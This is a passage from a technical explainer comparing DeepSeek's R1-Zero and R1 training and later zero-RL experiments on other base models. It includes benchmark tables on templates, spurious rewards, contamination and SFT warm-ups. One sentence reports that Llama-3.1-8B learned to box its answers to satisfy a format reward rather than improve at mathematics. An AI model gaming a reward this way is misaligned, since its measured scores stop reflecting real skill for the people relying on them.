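R1-Zero also became worse at following instructions. On IF-Eval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements such as a format, V3-Base scored 58.6% and R1-Zero 46.6%. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, R1-Zero scored 12.2%, against 49.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant DeepSeek built from the same base. R1-Zero's training for correct final answers on other kinds of tasks did not transfer to these.

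R1-Zero performed nearly as well as R1 on at least one test outside mathematics and code. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compared the two models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to require adaptation to unfamiliar problems. R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 15.8%, although R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle and R1 about 6,000. ARC Prize saw little or no incoherence in R1-Zero's reasoning on these puzzles. It concluded that SFT is unnecessary for accurate, legible reasoning where answers are easy to verify, but necessary for generality. The scores fit the first claim reasonably well, but because the two models nearly tied, the evidence for the second comes mostly from DeepSeek's own results.

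### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, and it used SFT twice:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of long worked solutions, the "cold-start data". This produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
2. It trained Dev1 by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards plus a reward for reasoning in a consistent language. This produced Dev2.
3. It used the model from the second stage to write new solutions, kept the correct ones, and added examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples. This produced Dev3.
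4. It trained Dev3 by reinforcement learning again, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. This produced R1.

R1 was trained from V3-Base on 800,000 supervised examples, followed by 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Its weights never went through the first two stages, so the earlier reinforcement learning affected R1 only through the solutions it helped produce. R1 is therefore a product of both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though people often attribute it to reinforcement learning alone.

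The cold-start data came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions for each of thousands of prompts and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated reasoning into the language of the question. R1's warm-up therefore gave V3-Base examples of answers that reinforcement learning had already found in a run without a warm-up.

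DeepSeek gives different reasons for this stage in the preprint and the supplement. In the preprint, it says it wanted to avoid an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning and asks whether a little good data could improve reasoning or speed up convergence. In the supplement, it calls the motivation "primarily product-driven" and says users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking in the first person.

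The warm-up did not stop language mixing either. DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same cold-start data. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable, but the coding score was slightly lower. So language mixing results partly from a reward that doesn't measure language, and a developer who skips SFT could fix it by adding the same language reward.

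DeepSeek also used unusually loose clipping in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, with $\varepsilon$ set to 10. In the GRPO formula, a good answer's probability ratio can then reach 11 before clipping removes any further gain. The lower limit is negative, so it never applies. DeepSeek found that smaller values cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while larger ones could make training unstable. A loose limit probably matters most for rare choices, whose probability must rise many times over before they become common.

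### What the stage scores show

These are some of the scores Guo and colleagues report. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
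| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The most useful comparison is between R1-Zero and Dev2. Both began as V3-Base and went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but only Dev2 had the warm-up first. R1-Zero did better on AIME, on the Chinese high-school olympiad CNMO, and on GPQA Diamond. Dev2 did better on programming and much better at following instructions. They tied on MATH-500.

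The AIME gap is small, at 3.9 points, or little more than one problem in 30. The gaps on CNMO and GPQA Diamond are harder to dismiss, because DeepSeek marks R1-Zero's scores on both as statistically significant, and both are higher than even the finished R1's. CNMO 2024 also took place after the July 2024 cutoff of V3-Base's training data, so memorization is unlikely to explain R1-Zero's lead there.

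This does not fit well with the preprint, in which DeepSeek wrote that cold-start data designed with "human priors" gave better performance than R1-Zero. But the preprint gave scores only for R1-Zero and the finished R1, which had also gone through second rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* accepted the claim as stated and called it unsurprising that the cold start made R1 better. The scores for the individual training stages support the claim for programming and following instructions, but not for mathematics or science.

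Dev1 shows what the warm-up did before any reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues describe its reasoning as partly degraded compared with R1-Zero and attribute this to the small size of the cold-start set. But Dev1 was not trained from R1-Zero and had none of its skill to lose, so V3-Base is the fairer comparison. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, and Dev1 scored 59.0% after a few thousand examples. So few examples are unlikely to have taught much new mathematics. Instead, they probably made V3-Base much more likely to write the kind of long, self-checking solution it could already produce some of the time.

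On AIME, then, SFT gave reinforcement learning a much higher starting score but did not raise the final score, as the coverage account roughly predicts for a base model that already succeeds fairly often. Instruction following improved almost entirely through SFT. Dev1 scored 71.7% on IF-Eval, and the reinforcement learning that produced Dev2 added only 0.3 points.

On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, Dev1 beat R1-Zero by 7.5 points without any reinforcement learning, even though R1-Zero had written much of the material behind Dev1's training data. Formatting probably doesn't explain the gap. The benchmark extracts code from a marked block, and R1-Zero was bad at presentation, but a formatting problem should affect easy questions too, and R1-Zero solved 98.1% of those, against 99.5% for Dev1. The gap was mostly on medium questions (58.8% against 73.3%) and hard ones (17.1% against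 23.2%). Better coding examples may be the reason, since the cold-start work included more than 7,600 competition programming problems with carefully filtered tests. Whatever the cause, SFT seems to have taught Dev1 something that R1-Zero had not learned in 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek argued that SFT on answers written by people holds reasoning back. Dev3, which is V3-Base after supervised training only, complicates that argument because it scored 78.1% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero. It learned from solutions written by a model, most of which a checker had confirmed. Its score suggests that the content of the examples matters more than whether SFT is used.

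### Why this is not a controlled comparison

DeepSeek did not set out to measure the effect of a warm-up, and R1-Zero and Dev2 differ in several other ways.

R1-Zero had far more reinforcement learning than Dev2. It took about 101,000 GPU-hours, while all of R1's training took about 41,000, so Dev2 used at most two fifths of R1-Zero's compute. Late in training, R1-Zero could also write answers of up to 65,536 tokens, while Dev2 was limited to 32,768. Dev2 was also trained with the language reward, which slightly lowers accuracy. Together, these differences could explain R1-Zero's lead in mathematics, and Dev2 might have overtaken it with equal compute.

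Counting only R1's 41,000 GPU-hours understates the compute behind the warm-up, though, because R1-Zero's run produced the raw material for it. A developer repeating R1 without access to a reasoning model would have to do both runs and also create the supervised data, which took DeepSeek about 5,000 GPU-hours.

It is also unclear whether the two models were trained on the same questions. DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's 10,400 steps as 1.6 passes over its data, or about 208,000 questions per pass, but the supplement lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions for reinforcement learning.

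V3-Base's web data also contains answers written by OpenAI models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. If those answers included worked solutions, the model had already had something like a weak supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check how much this mattered. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosing how it acquires data. The contamination weakens the broader claim that reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning without demonstrations, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between R1-Zero and R1, since it affects both.

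DeepSeek applied zero RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1 became the first reasoning model on the market. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Zero RL evidently doesn't need a base model that has seen o1-style reasoning. But the base model's training data could still have included ordinary machine-written solutions, which were common well before o1, so the experiment rules out only contamination by o1-style reasoning.

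### Smaller models, and learning from a larger one

The Qwen2-Math result also fits poorly with DeepSeek's advice to test zero RL on a sufficiently large model. Early in the project, the team tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they repeated themselves and gained no accuracy. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B was no larger than the first model that failed. It specialized in mathematics, which suggests that size was a proxy for coverage and that suitable pre-training can substitute for some of that size. DeepSeek doesn't identify the two models that failed or say how often they solved their training questions, so this remains a guess.

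DeepSeek then asked whether a smaller model should do its own exploring at all. It took Qwen2.5-32B, another base model from Alibaba, and trained one copy by zero RL on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another by distillation, which here means SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The preprint reports the results:

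| Benchmark | Zero RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 attempts | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model outscored the model trained by zero RL on every benchmark compared. On AIME, a single attempt by the distilled model was more accurate than a vote among 64 attempts by the zero-RL model. Even a distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on AIME, above the much larger zero-RL model, although it was weaker on science and programming.

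According to the theory, this happened because Qwen2.5-32B had to find good solutions by sampling from itself, while the distilled copy was trained on solutions that a model about 20 times larger had already found. DeepSeek calls distillation economical, which is true for anyone who can download the teacher, but the comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher.

These results are weak evidence for a warm-up in general. The distilled model was trained on 800,000 examples from a much stronger model, whereas R1's cold start used thousands. The comparison also used the distilled model without any reinforcement learning. The preprint mentions significant further gains from adding that step but gives no scores. The supplement plots scores for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, but the plot is a test of the language reward and includes no zero-RL model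 for comparison. Distillation also requires a better model to copy, which doesn't exist at the frontier. DeepSeek concluded that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### What developers did next

DeepSeek treated R1-Zero's recipe as incomplete. In the supplement, it calls both SFT and reinforcement learning indispensable to its pipeline, with SFT covering tasks such as creative writing that lack a reliable reward. Interconnects predicted that most researchers would skip the R1-Zero step because they wouldn't need it. Some groups tried both routes, including Xiaomi, which trained its MiMo model with and without an SFT warm-up. By 2026 the dispute had partly moved from whether to use examples to whose examples to use. Microsoft AI (2026), in the technical report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model, adopts the design principle that capabilities should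 be "learned, not inherited", and argues that distillation adds capabilities faster but makes a model harder to steer. A developer who accepts this objection to imitating another model could still begin with a short round of SFT on solutions from its own model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

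## Why some base models respond to reinforcement learning and others do not

DeepSeek's trials did not show why zero RL works on some base models and fails on others of the same size. Other groups have since run similar experiments on base models that anyone can download, so they could measure the models before and after training.

### How a template changes the starting score

Liu and colleagues tested six base models on their 500 MATH questions with three prompts. DeepSeek's R1 template presents the question in an imaginary conversation, with tags for the reasoning. The Qwen-Math template uses Alibaba's chat format and adds an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The third prompt was the question alone. For each model, the team chose the prompt that most often led it to answer, then sampled eight answers per question to measure pass@8.

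The Llama and DeepSeek models did best with the R1 template, while the three Qwen2.5 models did best with the bare question, which they answered every time, much as a chat assistant would. The Qwen2.5 models also had the highest pass@8, ahead of the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. This may partly explain why most replications of R1-Zero start from Qwen2.5.

The team then scored two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. These are the average scores, in percent:

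| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model has the same weights in every row, yet its score runs from 0.0 to 38.2. Coverage therefore belongs to a model and a prompt together. In the coverage coefficient, $x$ stands for everything the model reads before answering, template included, so a new template can change the reference policy's probability for every answer. (Greedy decoding produces only one answer per question, so the 0.0 does not prove that repeated sampling would find nothing.)

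Reinforcement learning can undo the damage from a bad template. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of the three prompts on several sets of questions. With a suitable set, the model averaged about 40% with every prompt. This was a gain of about 32 points with the R1 template but only about 7 with no template, so most of the apparent improvement under the R1 template came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

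The choice of questions mattered most when the template suited the model poorly. With the R1 template, test scores levelled off lower when the question set was narrow. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems much easier than the test questions, gave the best final result and nearly doubled the test score. Grade-school problems could hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so training probably reinforced sound reasoning habits it already had.

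The measured gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on the baseline. The team's best model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the Qwen-Math template for 27 hours on eight GPUs, averaged 51.4%. That is 24.9 points above the base model with the same template, but only 13.2 points above the base model with no template. Removing the template would therefore have provided 11.7 points, nearly half of the larger gain, without any training.

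### Why longer answers are weak evidence

GRPO's division by answer length may explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer, which people often take as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Suppose each wrong answer in a group has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO spreads that penalty over the answer's tokens, so a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets about −0.0012 per token and one of 5,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers. It also favors shorter correct answers, because they are reinforced more strongly per token than long ones.

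Dr. GRPO removes this incentive by dividing by a constant instead of by answer length. Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Answers grew longer under both as rewards rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the rewards had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy. Researchers who use PPO may have the same problem. PPO's published formula has no such bias, but all five open-source implementations that the team checked divide by answer length.

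The bias doesn't fully explain why answers get longer. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the division by each answer's length, and answers still grew in nine of the ten base models they trained. R1-Zero's correct and wrong answers were each about eight times as long as V3-Base's. If the bias were the main cause, one would expect a clearer difference, with the wrong answers growing faster.

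The content of the extra text varies by model. V3-Base already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but Liu and colleagues found that on nearly half the questions, its answers with reflection were no more accurate than its answers without it. They compared answers only from the finished model, so reflection might still have helped during training by making the model try more approaches.

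Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for specific behaviors, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, because keyword counts missed many of them. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B showed these behaviors from the start, and the frequency changed little even as their scores rose. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%. Mistral-7B's answers grew longer but became incoherent text in several languages that often ran to the length limit.

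### Ten base models with nearly the same recipe

Zeng and colleagues tested whether zero RL works outside the Qwen family. They trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, with eight answers per question and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives percentage scores before and after training. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

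| Base model | Training questions | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | easy | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | easy | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | easy | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | hard | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | medium | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 | 12.1 → 20.9 |
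| Qwen2.5-1.5B | hard | 55.7 → 74.4 | 29.6 → 59.0 | 18.5 → 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hard | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 40.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | 37.2 → 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | hard | 91.6 → 94.4 | 65.4 → 80.2 | 43.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | hard | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 45.9 → 61.9 |

Every model improved, and Mistral-Small-24B gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so large gains from zero RL are not limited to Qwen models. The weakest models improved mainly on easy problems. GSM8K accounts for about two thirds of Mistral-7B's average gain, and neither Mistral-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B solved any AIME problem in a single attempt, before or after training.

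Some of these gains probably come from learning to answer the prompt at all. After training on 8,000 mathematics problems, Mistral-Small-24B also rose from 31.7% to 78.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Mathematics problems can't have added that much knowledge of other subjects, so the base model must already have been able to answer most of the questions, but not in a form the test could score. The mathematics baselines may be too low for the same reason. Most of them also come from greedy decoding, while the trained models' scores come from sampling, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

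The team also adjusted the recipe for weaker models, giving them easier questions and a simpler prompt, because a complex prompt made them produce nonsense early in training. In their experiments, the best question difficulty depended on the model. Mistral-7B did worse as the questions got harder, and on the hardest set its answers grew longer with no gain in accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B did worse as the questions got easier.

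The share of mixed groups roughly predicts both results. If Mistral-7B's baseline score is its chance of success on every question, about 85% of its groups of eight would contain at least one correct answer on GSM8K, but only 29% would on MATH-500. The share would be lower still on the hard training set, which leaves out MATH's two easiest levels. Qwen2.5-7B has the opposite problem on GSM8K, where about 37% of its groups would contain only correct answers.

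A strict format reward also harmed training. Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any answer that was not in a box, so a correct answer without a box scored lower than a wrong answer inside one. Llama-3.1-8B, which had trouble following the format at first, learned to box its answers rather than improve at mathematics, and its training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the format from the start but still got worse later. DeepSeek used a format reward for R1-Zero without a similar collapse, perhaps because V3-Base is a much stronger model.

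Larger groups helped, as the coverage account predicts. With 32 answers per question instead of eight, Mistral-Small-24B scored about 6 points higher after 100 training steps. Groups of four or fewer made training unstable. Larger groups explore more widely, but they also give steadier estimates of each answer's advantage, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Groups of 32 require four times as much sampling as groups of eight.

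Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues, replicates the basic result with PPO instead of GRPO, using a Qwen2.5 base model and 57,000 questions from several mathematics collections. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 45.9% on the five benchmarks, about the same as Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B (45.1%) but below a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 (54.7%). Zero RL evidently doesn't depend on GRPO, but this project also started from Qwen2.5, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on the base model.

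### Mid-training as a way to widen coverage

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B under the same reinforcement learning, with 16 answers per question. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose substantially. Llama typically wrote a boxed answer first and then repeated itself up to the 4,096-token limit, and its scores barely improved or even fell. The questions may have been part of the problem, since they came from the hard set in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, on which Mistral-7B had collapsed.

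Two groups then tried to fix Llama with mid-training. Liu and colleagues compared three starting points, all with Dr. GRPO and the R1 template:

| Starting model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| The same, after mathematical web text (FineMath) | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, after FineMath and then question-and-answer text | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The model with the lowest score before reinforcement learning had the highest score afterward, exceeding the 17.1% of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. During mid-training, it was trained on questions and answers joined together with no template between them, and the team suspects Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math the same way. The result supports that suspicion, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scored zero with the R1 template and responds well to reinforcement learning.

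The mismatched template may explain how the model could learn from such a low start, even if models generally need a reasonable success rate before they can learn much. The model solved 0.6% of MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, and at that rate about 9% of groups of 16 answers would contain a correct one. From those groups, the model probably learns how to answer in this format, which helps with every other question, so a few early successes can lead to many more. A model that fails because it can't do the mathematics can't fix the problem by learning the format.

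Wang and colleagues varied the mid-training data more systematically, usually with 20 billion tokens per run. Mathematical web text alone made a large difference if its quality was high enough. The MegaMath-Web-Pro corpus brought significant gains after reinforcement learning, while FineMath-4plus brought only marginal ones and left the model repeating itself. Liu and colleagues got larger gains from FineMath, but they used a different algorithm, a different prompt and a mid-trained model that someone else had published, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

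Adding question-and-answer text to the web text used in mid-training, at one part in ten, had mixed effects. Short worked solutions alone did not help. Long solutions with reflection and backtracking helped a lot, but they also made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp rises in response length. When ordinary instruction data made up 1% of the mixture, the short solutions also helped, after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The question-and-answer text barely changed benchmark scores before reinforcement learning, so a developer relying only on those scores would have missed its value.

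Llama models that were mid-trained on 200 billion tokens, and then on 20 billion more that emphasized worked solutions, matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after reinforcement learning. The difference between the two families therefore seems to come mostly from their training data.

Whether this counts as skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is debatable. The question-and-answer stage in the Llama table differs from SFT mainly in that its loss covers the question as well as the answer, and the instruction data in *OctoThinker* consists of example dialogues. The web-text runs are better evidence that a model can gain coverage without demonstrations. Even there the distinction is unclear, because Wang and colleagues used an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite the pages in their own web corpus.

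### Random and wrong rewards

The favorable reading of the Qwen results is that correct rewards taught a base model to reason. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that could not have taught it much. Its score on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by these amounts:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
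| The base model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's use of code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and made up the output, because it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary language. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

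Experiments tested this explanation by directly changing the model's use of Python. Making each answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised the model's score by 15 points without training. When boxed answers were rewarded only if they contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. Rewards for wrong answers still improved results on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so Python use can't explain all the gains. These rewards may also help because some wrong answers follow mostly sound reasoning, which the reward then reinforces.

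Random rewards can push a model in a particular direction only if something makes their effects asymmetric, because GRPO's advantages average out to zero and the random pushes should otherwise cancel. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to clipping, which in practice applies to each token separately. Suppose the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 can never reach it, because it would need a probability of 1.08. Clipping can therefore stop the common token's probability from falling but not from rising, so that probability tends to drift upwards, and habits that are already common become more so.

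The clipping explanation is disputed. With clipping turned off, the team's main runs did not reproduce the gain over 650 steps, but performance in runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping bias does not explain the gains. According to the paper, a model that is already accurate produces few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce, so training on these rewards does it little harm and sometimes helps.

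Prompts can produce gains of a similar size. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Alibaba's default prompt. If that means percentage points, as in the team's paper, the model reached about 69%, which is also what Liu and colleagues measured with no template. Random rewards took it to about 71%, so nearly all of that gain was available without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several papers, including the team's, and argue that training should at least improve scores more than a few worked examples in the prompt do before a paper claims better reasoning.

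### Contamination

Qwen2.5-Math may also have seen the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Alibaba's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation questions are so similar.

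A model that can complete a benchmark question from memory may not know the answer, but it has quite likely seen a solution. Good coverage on that question would then come from memory and would be a poor guide to the model's chances on a new one. AIME 2025 is a better test because its questions date from after the training cutoff of every model in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on it, while other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Contamination therefore casts more doubt on the large gains from random rewards on old benchmarks than on zero RL itself.

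### A test with open pre-training data

Random rewards usually failed on other model families. Llama models and OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's model with public training data, improved little or got worse, although OLMo 2 did improve with correct rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied when in its training OLMo 2 becomes ready for reinforcement learning. They trained checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version for 500 steps each, with either correct or random rewards. The questions were synthetic arithmetic word problems, so memorization is unlikely to explain any gains.

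After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pre-training, at 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved 2.5% of the problems before RL, but correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards raised it by 4.3. The pre-training corpus was mostly web text, so a model can respond very well to zero RL on simple arithmetic before any mid-training.

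Random rewards worked only on checkpoints from mid-training, the stage where OLMo 2's developers used selected, task-focused data. Five billion tokens into that stage, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. Four of eight runs produced most of that gain, and across twelve mid-training checkpoints the average change ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points, with only three above 10. This inconsistency may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in OLMo 2. The gains during mid-training also suggest that similar data, without any leaked test questions, could explain Qwen's response to random rewards.

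Starting accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy after training. Two checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Coverage could still explain the difference, since checkpoints with the same average accuracy can have very different pass@k.

Another experiment is harder to explain by coverage alone. Mao and colleagues sampled answers from two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training, and gave the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers separately. With the pre-training checkpoint's answers, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5. With the mid-training checkpoint's answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Since both checkpoints saw the same answers and rewards, the difference must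 come from how each one changes during training, whereas coverage describes only what a model is likely to produce. Because the rewards were random, the experiment doesn't show how large the difference would be with correct ones.

The prompt mattered here as well. When the team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 random-reward runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. No run got above 23% when they also removed the instruction.

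Readiness also depended on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pre-training, OLMo 2 reached 97.5% with correct rewards on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only 8.5% on arithmetic. On Python programming problems, neither kind of reward produced clear gains until mid-training.

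## Experiments that compare starting with and without supervised examples

Developers can prepare a base model for reinforcement learning through mid-training or through a warm-up of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which takes far less data. To measure what the warm-up adds, researchers have to run the same reinforcement learning on two copies of one base model, only one of which has had SFT. The few experiments of this kind have produced conflicting results on whether SFT helps, probably because the groups chose very different SFT examples.

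### Short worked solutions

Zeng and colleagues tested the kind of SFT that was standard before R1. They started from Mistral-Small-24B, a true base model, and fine-tuned it on about 15,000 short worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They saved checkpoints after 100 and 500 steps, then ran the same reinforcement learning on both checkpoints and the original base model.

The fine-tuned versions began with much higher scores, but the base model ended with higher accuracy and longer answers. The version with 500 steps of SFT had the lowest peak accuracy. After 100 steps of SFT, rates of checking, backtracking and working through cases also peaked lower during reinforcement learning than without SFT. After 500 steps, checking and working through cases became much less common late in training.

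The team then repeated the experiment with OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of instructions and answers, and varied the amount of SFT more widely. These are the best percentage scores within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT steps before RL | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 45.0 | 49.6 |
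| 10 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 26.9 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 18.1 | 34.4 |
| 4,000 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 21.6 | 34.0 |

Each step used 512 examples, so about 10,000 examples were enough to lower the average score by 5 points. The decline levelled off after about 1,000 steps and was worst on the harder tests. Over 4,000 steps, the GSM8K score fell by 4.3 points, while the score on AMC, a high-school competition, fell by more than half.

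The apparent loss from 10 steps is too small to mean much. The average in the top row uses the model's score of 16.7% from a single attempt at AIME 2024, but the model averaged 13.1% over 32 attempts. The AIME scores in the other rows seem to be averages over several attempts, since one attempt at 30 problems can't produce the 10-step model's 10.4%. Using 13.1% in the top row would shrink the gap from 1.4 points to about 0.8.

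Mistral-Small-24B solved 43.6% of MATH-500 before any SFT or reinforcement learning, and at that rate about 99% of groups of eight answers would contain a correct one. SFT could therefore do little to help reinforcement learning find correct answers, but it could still make other useful behavior rarer. For example, if a base model checks its result in 2% of its answers, about 15% of groups of eight would contain at least one check. If SFT on short solutions cut that rate to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups would, and GRPO would have far fewer chances to reinforce checking.

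Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gains most when it starts directly from the base model. Their experiments support this, but only for one model and two sets of conventional examples. They also kept the settings they had used for zero RL, so larger groups or longer training might have narrowed the gap for the fine-tuned models. They suggest that a warm-up with long reasoning could avoid the smaller gains seen after fine-tuning on conventional examples.

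### Examples of longer reasoning

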